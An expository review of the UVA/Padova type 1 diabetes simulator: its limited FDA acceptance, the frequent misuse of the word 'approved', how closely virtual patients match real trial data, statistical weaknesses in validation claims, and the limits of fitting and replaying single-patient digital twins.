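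The Jaeb Center, a research-coordination centre in Florida, held a full copy of the simulator. Cobelli says that when an investigator in the JDRF group submitted a controller, the centre ran the virtual trials and the answer was yes, no or revise. Patek, Bequette and colleagues (2009) published guidelines for this kind of testing in *In silico preclinical trials: methodology and engineering guide*, with the stated aim of helping researchers obtain an IDE without testing on animals first.

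Viceconti and colleagues count 140 controller versions submitted for simulation between March 2008 and August 2014, 86 of them in 2009. These came from about 16 projects, an average of nearly nine versions per project before the team applied to the FDA. Repeated testing is a good way to weed out bad designs, but each team was testing on the same virtual population, so a version that passes on the ninth attempt may do so partly because it has been fitted to those particular patients.

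The virtual trials could also cover equipment failures. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump that jams at its maximum rate of 150 units an hour and empties its whole 300-unit reservoir. Three virtual patients began at a steady 110 mg/dL with no recent meal. The patient at the 99th percentile of insulin sensitivity fell to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes, after the pump had delivered about 94 units. A patient in the least sensitive tenth of the population took more than two hours. A study team can use such figures to work out how quickly its staff would have to notice a fault. A trial on eight dogs could not provide them for such a wide range of human patients.

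Kovatchev and colleagues write that good performance in simulation doesn't guarantee good performance in people, and that simulation is a prerequisite for clinical trials but cannot replace them. They also call it premature to claim "a FDA approval label" for the simulator, and prefer "FDA acceptance for certain types of preclinical experiments".

### One meal at a time

Dalla Man and colleagues wrote in 2014 that S2008 and S2013 "have been validated and accepted by FDA for a single meal scenario only", a limit that few users mention. The software can run any schedule of meals, but neither version models daily rhythms in the patient.

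People have used the simulator beyond this limit, starting with its developers. The 2009 paper by Kovatchev and colleagues compares two controllers over 72 hours with three meals a day, and much AI research runs similar tests for longer. Training a reinforcement-learning policy on weeks of simulated meals is well outside the accepted range, even with the official S2008 or S2013 software. Such tests can still be informative, particularly for finding controllers that fail, but the FDA's acceptance does not support them.

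S2017 was meant to remove the limit by adding a daily rhythm, but its regulatory status is much less clear than that of the earlier versions. Visentin and colleagues state that the FDA accepted the previous version in 2013. They claim only that the S2017 changes extend the simulator's "domain of validity" from a single meal to a single day. That is a scientific claim about how well the model matches data, and a regulator could accept or reject it. Cobelli's 2022 talk describes the simulator as a whole as FDA-accepted but gives a date only for the January 2008 acceptance. In *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison*, the Padova researchers cite the S2017 paper when they describe the tool as accepted, but they don't say which version the FDA reviewed. None of these sources shows that the FDA accepted S2017 itself.

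The FDA has probably looked at multi-meal simulations in at least one other case. In 2016 it approved the Dexcom G5 sensor for "nonadjunctive" use, meaning that patients could dose insulin from the sensor reading without confirming it by fingerstick. Viceconti and colleagues explain that a clinical trial of this question was nearly impossible because dangerous sensor errors are rare, so it would have needed a huge number of patients. Old records also can't show what would have happened if the patient had dosed from the other reading.

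The developers therefore simulated the decision. They combined 200 virtual bodies with 100 patterns of behaviour, such as alarm settings and how often the person does a fingerstick, for a total of 20,000 combinations. They then added another 20,000 for people who no longer feel the symptoms of low glucose. Each virtual person ate three meals a day. In the preliminary results that Viceconti and colleagues describe, dosing from the sensor was no worse than dosing from fingersticks and reduced the time spent below 70 mg/dL.

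Cobelli lists the G5 decision among the simulator's applications. That decision went well beyond replacing tests in dogs, because the simulation replaced a comparison in people. But the FDA approved a new use for a sensor, and the 40,000 combinations came from only 200 simulated bodies.

### "FDA-approved"

FDA approval of a medical device normally means that a company has shown reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for a stated use, and may sell it. Nobody has shown this for the simulator, or needed to. The confusion may have started with the first trial, because the FDA did approve the request to run that human study in 2008, and the UVA Health release calls this an "approval". Later papers apply the word to the software instead.

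*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, for example, calls UVA/Padova "the only FDA-approved simulator" for validating control algorithms. The slip matters little there because the study uses a different simulator. It matters more in *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, which says the simulator "has been approved by the FDA" as a replacement for preclinical trials and then reports experiments on 10 virtual adults in an open-source Python version. A reader could easily assume that the FDA had examined the code that produced the results.

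*In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller* describes "the FDA-approved S2017 population" and then modifies the simulator to study insulin delivery and glucose sensing inside the abdomen. "Approved" is the wrong word, the status of the S2017 version is doubtful, and the FDA had not reviewed the abdominal modification in 2008 or 2013. Other writers are more careful. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, a study of deep reinforcement learning, uses "accepted".

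The universities have sometimes been inexact too. University of Virginia's *Commercially Available U.Va. Diabetes Simulator Accelerating the Pace of Research and Development* (2011) announced that the Epsilon Group, a local research firm, would sell the software, which about 60 sites were already using in a test version. The announcement correctly says "accepted", but it describes the model as built on data from 300 people with type 1 diabetes. The 300 are virtual patients, whose variability comes from 204 people without the disease.

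The equations are public, so a faithful copy of the official program with the same parameters should produce the same curves, but it is hard to know whether a copy is faithful. Researchers had been using simglucose for years before Manuel found its unit error. Simglucose may be perfectly adequate for comparing two learning algorithms, but it has no standing with the FDA, and a paper that relies on it has to defend it with evidence.

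### How the FDA judges models now

In 2008 there was no general rule for deciding when to trust a simulation. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces how one developed. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for judging the credibility of models of medical devices. In 2023 the FDA extended it in guidance on computational modelling in device submissions. That guidance remains the agency's framework in 2026.

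The central idea is the context of use, a statement of exactly what question the model will help to answer and how. Credibility is judged for a particular context of use, so a model can be good enough for one decision and not for another. The applicant then assesses the model risk, which depends on the model's influence (how much the decision relies on it compared with other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence has to be.

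These terms also fit the original decision, although nobody used them at the time. The question was whether a controller was safe enough for a first, small study at a hospital. The model's influence was high because there were no animal results to consider alongside it. The consequence of an error was limited because trained staff could stop the pump and give glucose. If a company used the same simulation runs to argue that a language model could safely control a child's insulin overnight at home, the evidence that was enough in 2008 would fall far short, because a wrong decision could kill.

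The guidance sorts supporting evidence into eight categories, including checks that the code solves its equations correctly, comparisons with laboratory and human data, and estimates of uncertainty. The category closest to the simulator's history is population-based validation, which compares the spread of results across virtual patients with the spread in a clinical dataset. The developers did something similar for S2008 when they checked whether the virtual population reproduced the range of correction factors seen in real adults and children. Balmus and colleagues note that the guidance makes no specific recommendations on how to generate a virtual population. The guidance therefore doesn't resolve the doubt about basing the simulator's population on people without diabetes.

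Researchers who use an accepted simulator for a new question often don't state the context of use. Balmus and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Diaz and others, who used 100 virtual adults to test whether two faster-acting insulins would improve glucose control. The simulated insulin levels matched measurements from 19 people, but the researchers had used those same measurements to calibrate the model. The study had no independent check and no stated context of use, and the FDA's acceptance of the simulator for testing controllers provides neither.

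### Animal testing since then

Rules for drugs have moved towards what the FDA allowed for insulin controllers in 2008. The FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which Congress passed in 2022, removed the requirement for animal tests before human trials of a new drug and explicitly allowed computer models as an alternative. In April 2025 the agency announced a plan to phase out animal testing requirements for monoclonal antibodies and some other drugs. In January 2026 the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, adopted its M15 guideline on modelling in drug development. M15 uses the same idea of context of use and adds "model impact", meaning how far a model's proposed use departs from what regulators normally expect. These changes are relevant to simulated trials of new insulins, which are drugs, but dosing controllers are devices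 and fall under the 2023 guidance.

The opinion piece *In Silico Research Is Rewriting the Rules of Drug Development* goes much further, arguing that simulation should now be obligatory and that exposing people or animals to experimental risk is indefensible wherever a validated alternative exists. But validating a model for one meal does not validate it for a week, and the piece gives no way to decide when a model counts as validated.

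Diabetes researchers still disagree about whether insulin-dosing algorithms should be tested on animals. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, a review, states that nobody has used animal experiments to design artificial pancreas algorithms since the 2008 acceptance. That is no longer true. *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* describes a test of a model predictive controller on live rats. The researchers argue that no set of simulated scenarios can include every disturbance a real system will meet, and conclude that simulations must pass a test in living animals before anyone relies on them in human trials. Regulators don't require such a test, since the Virginia trial went ahead without one. The advice still has some engineering merit, because a rat can expose a problem that nobody thought to program into a simulator. But rat tests can also mislead,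 because rats don't absorb or respond to insulin as people do. Viceconti and colleagues argue that an animal is not "more real" than a computer model just because it is alive, and they would judge both by how accurately they predict a product's effect in people.

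## How closely do virtual patients match real ones?

The FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator six years before the simulator's developers first published a comparison with glucose curves from a clinical trial. They had checked summary figures such as correction factors earlier, but Visentin writes that nobody had tested the simulator against trial data from people with type 1 diabetes. In the comparisons since then, the average glucose of a virtual group is usually close to that of a real group. The match is weaker for low glucose and for individual people, and researchers have hardly tested whether the model predicts the effect of a changed dose.

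### Three claims behind one word

The word "validated" causes some confusion because researchers use it for at least three claims, which need different evidence. For example, the review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* describes the simulator as "validated only in silico", meaning on a computer, and then reports that its simulated days closely follow real sensor data.

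One claim about virtual patients is that, as a group, they have the same spread of outcomes as real patients given the same treatment. Researchers test this by treating both groups alike and comparing the whole distribution of outcomes, including the worst ones.

The claim at the individual level is that a virtual patient reproduces one person's glucose curve. To test this, researchers should choose the virtual patient using part of the person's data and check it against the rest, because a flexible model can fit almost any curve used to tune it.

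One claim about a virtual patient is that it correctly predicts how glucose changes when the insulin dose changes. Evidence for this has to come from people who took different doses in otherwise similar conditions, either the same people on different days or randomised groups. Controller tests depend heavily on this claim because a new controller will give doses that don't appear in existing records.

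A model can fit a glucose curve perfectly and still get the dose wrong. Suppose a person eats 60 g of carbohydrate and takes 4 units of insulin, and their glucose rises by 40 mg/dL. In one virtual patient, each gram raises glucose by 4 mg/dL and each unit lowers it by 50, so the change is 240 − 200 = 40. In another, each gram raises it by 3 and each unit lowers it by 35, so the change is 180 − 140 = 40. Both fit, but a fifth unit would lower glucose by 50 mg/dL in the first and 35 in the second. Visentin notes that the full model has the same weakness when researchers fit it only to glucose and insulin readings.

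### Ninety-six glucose curves

In early closed-loop trials, patients had far more episodes of low glucose than the S2008 simulator had predicted. The developers responded with S2013, then tested both versions in *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014). They used data from 24 adults who each spent two 22-hour stays in hospital, one on their usual pump settings and one on a controller. Each person ate the same dinner (about 71 g of carbohydrate) and breakfast (about 53 g) during both stays, which gave 96 glucose curves (24 adults × 2 stays × 2 meals).

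For each curve, the developers gave all 100 virtual adults the recorded meal and the recorded insulin, and kept the one with the highest score on

FIT = 1 − √[Σ(Gmeas − Gsim)² / Σ(Gmeas − Gmean)²]

Gmeas is the measured glucose, Gsim the simulated glucose and Gmean the average of the measurements. A perfect match scores 1, and a flat line at the person's average scores 0. The developers then compared the 96 selected curves with the real ones:

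| | Real patients | S2013 | S2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 156.9 | 157.3 | 155.9 |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 33.9% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 32 | 19 |

S2008 underestimated time below 70 mg/dL by more than a third, and S2013 overestimated it by more than half. Both differences were statistically significant. According to the published summary, S2013 reproduces the frequency of lows well. That is fair for the number of episodes, but the simulated episodes lasted much longer on average than real ones. S2013 was still a clear improvement. When the developers scored how clinically serious each disagreement was, 86% of S2013's points in the low range were accurate or harmlessly wrong, against 41% for S2008. Overestimating time spent low is also safer than underestimating it in a safety test, though it could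 push engineers towards overcautious controllers.

The close averages are less impressive than they look, because the developers chose the closest of 100 virtual candidates for each real curve. The result shows that the virtual population is varied enough to contain a close match for most real curves. That is useful, but to represent real patients, the population must also contain each kind of patient in the same proportion as a clinic does. Testing that would require comparing the whole virtual group with the whole real one, without selection.

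The matched virtual patients weren't much like the real ones in other ways, with body weight differing by 18% on average and carbohydrate ratio by 67%. Visentin replies that a virtual patient's ratio is the best one for that patient, while a real person's may be badly set. The ratios differed by more than 50% in 23 cases, and Visentin judges that in 14 of them the real person would have done better with a ratio closer to the virtual one. For instance, one person had a low while using 7 g per unit, and the simulated low disappeared at 15 g per unit. When Visentin searched only among virtual adults with a similar ratio, eight curves had no match, and all eight included lows.

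This reply is plausible, since many people dose imperfectly. But it relies on the model's estimate of what a smaller dose would have done, so it assumes the dose claim is true. It also leaves nine of the 23 cases unexplained.

No single virtual adult could match a real person's glucose after both dinner and breakfast. Visentin attributes this to the virtual adults' fixed insulin sensitivity and to differences between the meals, and acknowledges that finding matches does not prove that the model or its parameter distribution is right.

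The developers could have tested the dose claim with the trial's data, because each person ate the same meals on both stays but received different insulin. They could have chosen a virtual adult based on one stay, given it the insulin from the other, and compared the predicted curve with the real one. Instead, they pooled the stays, reasoning that the algorithm didn't matter because each virtual adult received the recorded insulin. Day-to-day variation would have made the results noisier, but a consistent error across 24 people should still have shown up.

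### Breakfast, lunch and dinner

The failure to match two meals in one person was a reason to add the daily rhythm that later went into S2017. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2015), in *Circadian variability of insulin sensitivity*, built it from the 20-person meal study, then simulated the same three 50 g meals in 100 virtual adults. The table gives the average rise above resting glucose and the time it took to peak:

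| Meal | Rise, real (mg/dL) | Rise, simulated (mg/dL) | Time to peak, real (min) | Time to peak, simulated (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 136 | 109 | 81 | 125 |
| Lunch | 126 | 80 | 74 | 96 |
| Dinner | 125 | 81 | 68 | 94 |

The simulated peaks were 20 to 37% lower than the real ones and came 22 to 44 minutes later. The difference between breakfast and lunch was also too large. Simulated glucose rose 29 mg/dL higher after breakfast than after lunch, compared with 10 mg/dL in real people. The developers compared the differences between meals in the real and simulated groups and found no statistically significant discrepancy. But there were only 20 real people, and their peaks varied by 40 or 50 mg/dL, so the test could easily have missed a real discrepancy.

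The test was easy in two other ways. The same 20 people supplied both the daily patterns and the data for checking them. The developers cut the simulated boluses by 2 units on average. With its best bolus, a virtual patient returns to target within three hours, but the real people were still well above target after six hours.

Visentin attributes the lower simulated peaks to insulin sensitivity. The real people's carbohydrate ratios averaged 8.6 g per unit and the virtual adults' 15.9, so a unit of insulin did less in the real group. That explanation is probably right, but it means the virtual population did not match the real one. Ratios in the virtual group run from 7 to 30, so a typical member of the real group would be near its insulin-resistant end. The S2008 average of 10.5 was closer to the real group's.

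Evidence from a larger group is harder to interpret. In *One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects*, Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli (2016) fitted the model to data from 47 people who each had three 23-hour hospital stays. The model fit well only after they let insulin sensitivity differ between breakfast and the other meals. They used measured blood insulin levels as an input, so the study didn't test the model of insulin absorption under the skin.

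The fitted parameters mostly resembled those of the simulator's population, partly because the method penalises values that move away from that population. Visentin argues that the data could still outweigh the penalty. For example, the parameter for the fastest stomach emptying was 0.040 per minute at breakfast but about 0.03 at lunch and dinner. Visentin also repeated the fit, using each round's results as the starting population for the next. The parameters changed by only a few per cent, which shows that the estimates are stable but doesn't rule out error.

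Visentin's thesis reports no significant difference in insulin sensitivity between the 47 people and the virtual adults, but Resalat and colleagues interpret the published study as showing that the people's sensitivity was about 30% below the simulator's nominal values. If they are right, S2013's adults respond too strongly to insulin, which would fit both the carbohydrate ratios and the excess time below 70 mg/dL. A controller with a fixed dosing rule would then cause more low glucose in the virtual adults than in real people, and would bring high glucose down more easily.

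### Twenty patients under the same controller

For the OHSU simulator, Resalat and colleagues ran the controller on the virtual patients instead of replaying recorded insulin. Twenty adults had worn an automated system for three and a half days, once with insulin alone and once with insulin and glucagon. For each person, the researchers generated 100 virtual patients from that person's weight and insulin use, and kept the one whose total daily insulin was closest to the real person's. The chosen virtual patients got the same meals, exercise and controller as the real people. The researchers added sensor noise, random meal errors of up to 30% and a daily rhythm in insulin sensitivity.

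With insulin alone, the real patients spent 74.3% of the time in range and the virtual patients 78.1% (p = 0.11). They spent 2.8% and 3.4% of the time below 70 mg/dL, respectively. The researchers concluded that the two groups performed comparably.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the p-value. A p-value of 0.11 means that a gap at least this big would appear about 11% of the time if there were no true difference, not that "no difference" is likely. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −1 to +8.5 percentage points, so the simulator could be overstating the controller's results by two hours a day. Sarkar's language model beat a conventional dose calculation by only 3.7 points in simulation, though an error that affected both controllers equally wouldn't change the difference between them.

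To show that two groups match, researchers choose in advance the largest difference they would accept, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference (usually the 90% interval) falls within that limit in both directions. With 20 pairs, this study's interval extends roughly 4 points on each side, so it could not have shown a match within 3 points even if the two averages had been identical.

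The t-test also compares only averages, but the claim about the population is about spread. Time in range had a standard deviation of 8.1 points in the real patients and 5.1 in the virtual ones, and 10.9 and 5.5 in the trial with glucagon. The virtual groups had too few patients who did very well or very badly, so testing a controller on them would understate how badly it can do in the patients who fare worst.

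The individual matches were poor. On average, a virtual patient's time in range differed by 8.4 points from that of the person it represented. If the real values follow a bell curve, guessing the group average for everyone would be off by only about 6.5 points. This comparison is a little unfair to the virtual patients, because nobody knows a trial's average in advance and no model can predict all of a person's day-to-day variation. In the glucagon trial, the virtual patients did about as well as guessing the average, with an error of 8.3 points against 8.7.

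Resalat and colleagues made the same comparison with the free version of the UVA/Padova simulator, on the one full day without exercise. They could use only 10 of the 20 meal schedules because that version deletes any meal within 30 minutes of the previous one.

| | Real patients | OHSU | UVA/Padova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 74.5% | 82.6% | 69.6% |
| p-value for that gap | – | 0.16 | 0.67 |
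| Average error per person (points) | – | 15.8 | 33.4 |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0.8% | 2.0% | 0% |

UVA/Padova has a much higher p-value, but its errors for individual people are twice as large. The p-value is high partly because widely scattered errors make it harder for a t-test to detect a difference in averages, so a high p-value doesn't prove that virtual patients match real ones.

Resalat and colleagues admit that the individual errors were higher than they would like. They point to uncertain meal sizes, unknown timing of the sugar patients took to treat lows, a guessed daily rhythm, a single assumption about muscle use during exercise, and a noise model for an older sensor than the trial used. These explanations are reasonable, but anyone using the simulator to test a new controller will face most of the same uncertainties.

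They also answer the objection that they used only one controller by saying that any control algorithm can now run on their virtual patients. It can, but that doesn't make the results accurate. A controller partly corrects for errors in the model. If a virtual patient needs more insulin than the real person, the controller gives more, and glucose reaches about the same level. Another controller may correct less of the error. With this controller, the real patients also spent only 2.8% of the time below 70 mg/dL, so the trial provides little evidence of how accurate the model is when a more aggressive controller drives glucose lower.

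### Choosing virtual patients to fit a trial

Another approach is to start with a large virtual population and keep the part that resembles a trial. In *Distribution-Based Sub-Population Selection (DSPS)*, Ganji, El Fathi and colleagues (2024) did this for type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. Their simulator, the UVA Virtual Lab, has 6,062 virtual people. They aimed to match one arm of a 26-week trial in which patients new to insulin took degludec, a long-acting insulin, and adjusted the dose twice a week.

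The method gives each virtual person i a probability p of selection and makes the total as large as possible under these conditions:

Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − M) = 0 for every average M in the trial

Σ pᵢ[(xᵢ − M)² − V] = 0 for every variance V, apart from a small-sample correction

0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ 1

Here x is a measurement such as weight or fasting glucose. Suppose three virtual people have values of 7, 8 and 10 and the trial average is 8. Their differences from the average are −1, 0 and +2, so probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.5 satisfy the first condition. The researchers allow a small error in each condition because exact equality isn't necessary.

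When the selection used all the trial's data, the selected group's averages and standard deviations were within about 1% of the trial's. But the group had been selected to match those same numbers. The method adjusted 6,062 probabilities to match a few dozen targets, so a close match mainly shows that a suitable subgroup exists.

Selection can also hide a fault in the model. Ganji and colleagues assume that every virtual patient follows the dosing instructions perfectly, and acknowledge that real patients don't. If each unit of insulin taken lowers fasting glucose by 2 mg/dL, but patients skip one dose in five, the trial will show a fall of 1.6 mg/dL per prescribed unit. The method will then select virtual patients who take every dose but respond more weakly, at 1.6 mg/dL per unit, and this group will closely match the trial. If a researcher uses the group to simulate a weekly injection that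 nobody forgets, the predicted effect will be a fifth too small.

The researchers also tried a harder test, selecting people using only the early weeks, such as weeks 0 and 4, and forecasting the rest. This guards against simple overfitting, but the patients were still on the same insulin with the same rule for adjusting it. Selecting on one arm of the trial and predicting another would come closer to testing the dose claim. The trial also had arms on liraglutide, a different diabetes drug, and on the two drugs combined. Novo Nordisk, which makes degludec, funded the work.

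The dose claim is best tested in simulation first and then in a trial. The Padova team and the drug company Sanofi followed this order in *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison*, which compared glargine with degludec, and used the results to design a trial in people. They gave 100 virtual patients each insulin for 12 weeks and predicted that glucose would be between 70 and 140 mg/dL for almost the same share of the time, 39.5% on glargine and 38.9% on degludec. With a stricter rule for raising the dose, the figures were 56.8% and 57.4%.

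A forecast of no difference between two insulins is a weak test of a simulator, because patients adjust the dose of either one until they reach the same fasting target. The forecast that the stricter rule adds about 18 points is a much stronger test, but checking it would require a trial that randomly assigns people to the two dosing rules.

### What the standard model leaves out

The equations that Dalla Man and colleagues published for S2013 take only carbohydrate in grams, insulin and injected glucagon as inputs, besides the patient's own parameters. A simulation leaves out anything else that changes a real person's glucose unless a researcher alters the parameters by hand or adds equations.

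| Left out | Usual effect in people | What researchers have added or can do |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Lowers glucose during activity and for hours afterwards, though very intense effort can raise it | Extra equations in the OHSU and Deichmann models |
| Illness | Raises insulin needs for days | Lower the insulin sensitivity parameters by hand |
| Stress | Can raise glucose through hormones such as cortisol and adrenaline | The same |
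| Menstrual cycle | Can raise insulin needs for several days a month | The same, on a monthly schedule |
| Fat and protein in meals | Delay and prolong the rise in glucose | Slow down stomach emptying by hand |
| Infusion-set failure | Cuts off some or all of the insulin | Reduce the insulin reaching the skin |
| Patient behaviour | Miscounted carbohydrate, late or missed boluses | Separate modules around the model |

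For the last row, Vettoretti, Facchinetti and colleagues (2018), in *Type 1 diabetes patient decision simulator*, connected the UVA/Padova equations to other modules to simulate realistic treatment over many days. The glargine and degludec study used their model of carbohydrate-counting errors.

A simulator can include a feature that has barely been tested against real patients. The comparison of the OHSU simulator with 20 patients included its exercise equations, but those patients exercised for only two 45-minute sessions in 84 hours, so an error in the equations would hardly have changed the overall time in range.

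S2017's daily rhythm doesn't reproduce the effects of illness or the menstrual cycle. In the version Visentin describes, each patient's insulin sensitivity changes by a new random factor at every meal, usually staying within 40% of its normal value. These changes largely cancel out over a week, while an infection can keep insulin needs high all week. A controller that adapts slowly could handle the random changes well but do badly during an infection.

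The meal model has a similar mismatch with real patients. It draws on data from 204 people who ate a meal with fast-absorbing carbohydrate in jelly. The 47 patients with type 1 diabetes ate ordinary solid food, and their stomachs emptied more slowly at lunch and dinner than the simulator's parameters imply. Visentin calls for an absorption model that accounts for what is in the meal.

When an insulin pump's tube blocks, the simulated patient's glucose rises, but the equations don't include ketones, the acids that make a lack of insulin dangerous. The simulator therefore can't show ketoacidosis, and a controller that leaves a patient without insulin is penalized only for high glucose.

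All the participants with type 1 diabetes in the published comparisons were adults, so these studies provide no direct evidence about the virtual children and adolescents on whom researchers also test controllers. The evidence for S2013 comes from 100 virtual adults and the official equations, whereas *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tests an AI controller on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children in simglucose. The paper describes the UVA/Padova simulator as having "extremely high clinical relevance and reliability", but none of the comparisons above supports that description for the ten children.

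## Can a simulator be fitted to one real patient?

Researchers can adjust a model until it closely reproduces one person's recorded glucose. It is much harder to know whether the fitted model also predicts what a different dose would have done. So far the evidence supports such predictions for small changes in insulin and for averages over groups of people.

A digital twin is a model fitted to one real person's data and used to simulate that person. *Improving glycemic control in critically ill patients* calls these models "clones" and contrasts them with generic virtual patients, which predict only how a group will respond. The UVA/Padova population is generic in this sense.

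### Replaying a recorded day

In diabetes research, the main use of a twin is replay. A researcher takes a day that has already happened, changes the insulin and recalculates the glucose. Patek and colleagues published an early version, the net effect method, in 2016, and Vettoretti explains it in a doctoral thesis. It has four steps:

1. Collect the sensor readings and the pump's record for the same day, and rescale the sensor curve so that it passes through any fingerstick measurements.
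2. Choose the model's parameters. The model is the minimal model with compartments added for the gut, the insulin under the skin and the sensor. Ten of its 13 parameters have the same value for everyone. The other three are body weight, resting glucose and insulin sensitivity. Formulas estimate resting glucose from HbA1c (a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months) and insulin sensitivity from the person's daily insulin.
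3. Calculate how fast glucose would have had to enter the gut for the model to reproduce the recorded glucose, given the recorded insulin. This is the added signal. It contains the meals, but also exercise, changes in insulin sensitivity and the model's own errors.
4. Run the model again with a different insulin record and the same signal.

The whole day fits in one equation:

y = Θu + Ωω

Here y lists the glucose readings as differences from the resting level, u lists the insulin deliveries as differences from the basal rate, and ω is the added signal. The matrix Θ gives the effect of insulin delivered at one time on glucose at each later time, and Ω does the same for the signal. The researcher knows y and u and solves for ω. The replay then uses a new insulin record, u_new:

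y_new = Θu_new + Ωω

If the signal reproduces the record exactly, subtracting the first equation from the second gives

y_new − y = Θ(u_new − u)

The signal gives the replay the right starting curve, with that day's meals and exercise built in, but it cancels out of the predicted effect of a new dose, which comes entirely from Θ. In this early version, Θ depends on the person only through weight, HbA1c and daily insulin, so two people with the same values for all three get the same predicted effect, however differently their glucose behaved.

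### Two twins that fit the same day

Suppose a 70 kg person with an HbA1c of 6.5% uses 40 units of insulin a day, half of it basal. The formulas give a resting glucose of 140 mg/dL, and the resulting model, twin A, predicts that one extra unit lowers glucose by about 30 mg/dL three hours later. Twin B is identical except that its insulin sensitivity is 50% higher, so one extra unit lowers glucose by about 44 mg/dL. The person takes 5 units with a meal, and three hours later the sensor reads 180 mg/dL, 40 above the resting level.

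| Three hours after the meal (mg/dL) | Twin A | Twin B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the 5 units | −150 | −220 |
| Added signal needed to match the reading | +190 | +260 |
| Glucose with 5 units | 180 | 180 |
| Replayed glucose with 8 units | 90 | 48 |

Both twins match the recorded reading exactly, yet one predicts that 8 units would have been a good dose and the other predicts that it would have caused a dangerous low. Differences of this size between people are common. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* (Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues, 2026) lists the settings of 13 people with type 1 diabetes, two of whom weigh 63 and 64 kg but have correction factors of 31.5 and 72.7 mg/dL per unit.

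The example also shows why the added signal is risky. Suppose twin B is correct but the researcher uses twin A, which understates the effect of each unit of insulin by 14 mg/dL. The meal raises glucose by 260 mg/dL, but the estimated signal is only +190 because it includes the 70 mg/dL error from the 5 units taken. If the person had taken 8 units that day, the estimated signal would have been +148. Replay assumes that the signal stays the same when the dose changes, which Vettoretti identifies as one of the method's critical assumptions.

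A parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value. Some parameters aren't identifiable even from perfect data, and this can be harmless. In the model above, the fraction of a meal that reaches the blood affects predictions only when divided by the volume it spreads through, so halving both leaves every predicted curve unchanged, whatever the dose. But noisy data from ordinary life also leave other parameters undetermined, and this is harmful. Villa Tamayo, in *Optimization and Adaptation of Insulin Therapy Profiles in Type 1 Diabetes*, found that several parameters of a minimal model are identifiable in theory, but researchers can consistently estimate only a few in practice, such as insulin sensitivity and the person's usual glucose level.

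One remedy is to fill the gaps with knowledge about other people, as Visentin and colleagues did in the one-day cloning study of 47 people. Their Bayesian method looks for the parameter list x that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (measured glucose − model glucose)²/σ² + (x − μ)ᵀ Σₓ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The first part measures how badly the model fits, where σ is the typical measurement error. The second is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average virtual patient, where μ and Σₓ are the averages and covariances of the simulator's population. If the data barely constrain a parameter, the second part keeps it near the value expected from the population.

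Insulin sensitivity changed during the day, with no pattern common to everyone. The model explained about 96% of the variation in the glucose curves, but this figure measures its fit at the doses people actually took. Where the data were uninformative, a prediction for a new dose relies on information from the population.

Neural networks fitted to one person's record can have a worse problem. They can learn that insulin raises glucose, because people take insulin when their glucose is high or rising. Ibrahim and colleagues trained networks on the 13 people above, then repeated the work on 12 others from a public dataset. The network with the lowest error for the next reading had no physiology built in. For forecasts one and two hours ahead, repeating the last reading was more accurate than every network, although that rule ignores insulin.

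The researchers then raised the insulin dose in steps and checked whether predicted glucose fell. It fell if they had penalised the network during training for responding in the wrong direction, and rose if they had not. The test covers only the direction of the response, so a network could pass it and still get the size of the effect badly wrong.

Murphy explains that a better method can't fully solve the problem of fitting a simulator to one patient, because passive observation usually doesn't provide enough information to determine a model with hidden states. Deliberately changing the inputs can distinguish between explanations that fit the passive data equally well. For a simulator of one patient, this would mean collecting data from that patient on noticeably different insulin doses.

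### How large a change can replay handle?

Deichmann and colleagues replayed one participant's day with the lunch bolus at 50% and 150% of its actual size. Simulated glucose moved in the expected direction, and the curves nearly met again after dinner. This illustrates the technique but doesn't test it, because the participant took only the actual dose that day and there are no glucose measurements for the other two.

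Researchers have therefore usually tested replay on virtual patients, where they can calculate the correct answer. Patek and colleagues changed the basal rate enough to move average glucose by 10% or 20%, and the replayed curves differed from the UVA/Padova simulator's by about 5% and 8% on average. They tested only basal changes, but a later study used replay to add and resize boluses in data from 56 real people. It concluded that reducing glucose sensors' average error below 10% would bring little benefit, and other researchers cited this in support of the Dexcom G5.

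Vettoretti tested those larger changes on the UVA/Padova simulator, using a representative virtual patient for each kind:

| Change in treatment | How the replay compared with the simulator |
|---|---|
| Basal insulin up or down by 10% | Close match |
| Basal insulin up or down by 50% | Too much time with low or high glucose |
| Smaller bolus to prevent a low | Suggested too small a reduction |
| Extra bolus for high glucose | Too little time with high glucose |
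| Extra carbohydrate for a low | Too much time with low glucose |

In every insulin error, the replay overstated the effect of changing the dose. One likely reason is that the method uses a linear version of the model, in which a unit of insulin lowers glucose by the same amount whatever the starting level. For someone with a resting level of 140 mg/dL, this makes insulin's effect at 70 mg/dL twice as large as in the original minimal model. The overstatement is worrying because a patient who followed the replay's advice on preventing low glucose would still have taken too much insulin.

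A later version from the University of Virginia estimates each person's insulin sensitivity and meal absorption before calculating the signal. On simulated UVA/Padova patients, this reduced the average error by about 9 percentage points for basal changes and 6 for boluses, and the error stayed below 10% across a wide range of changes.

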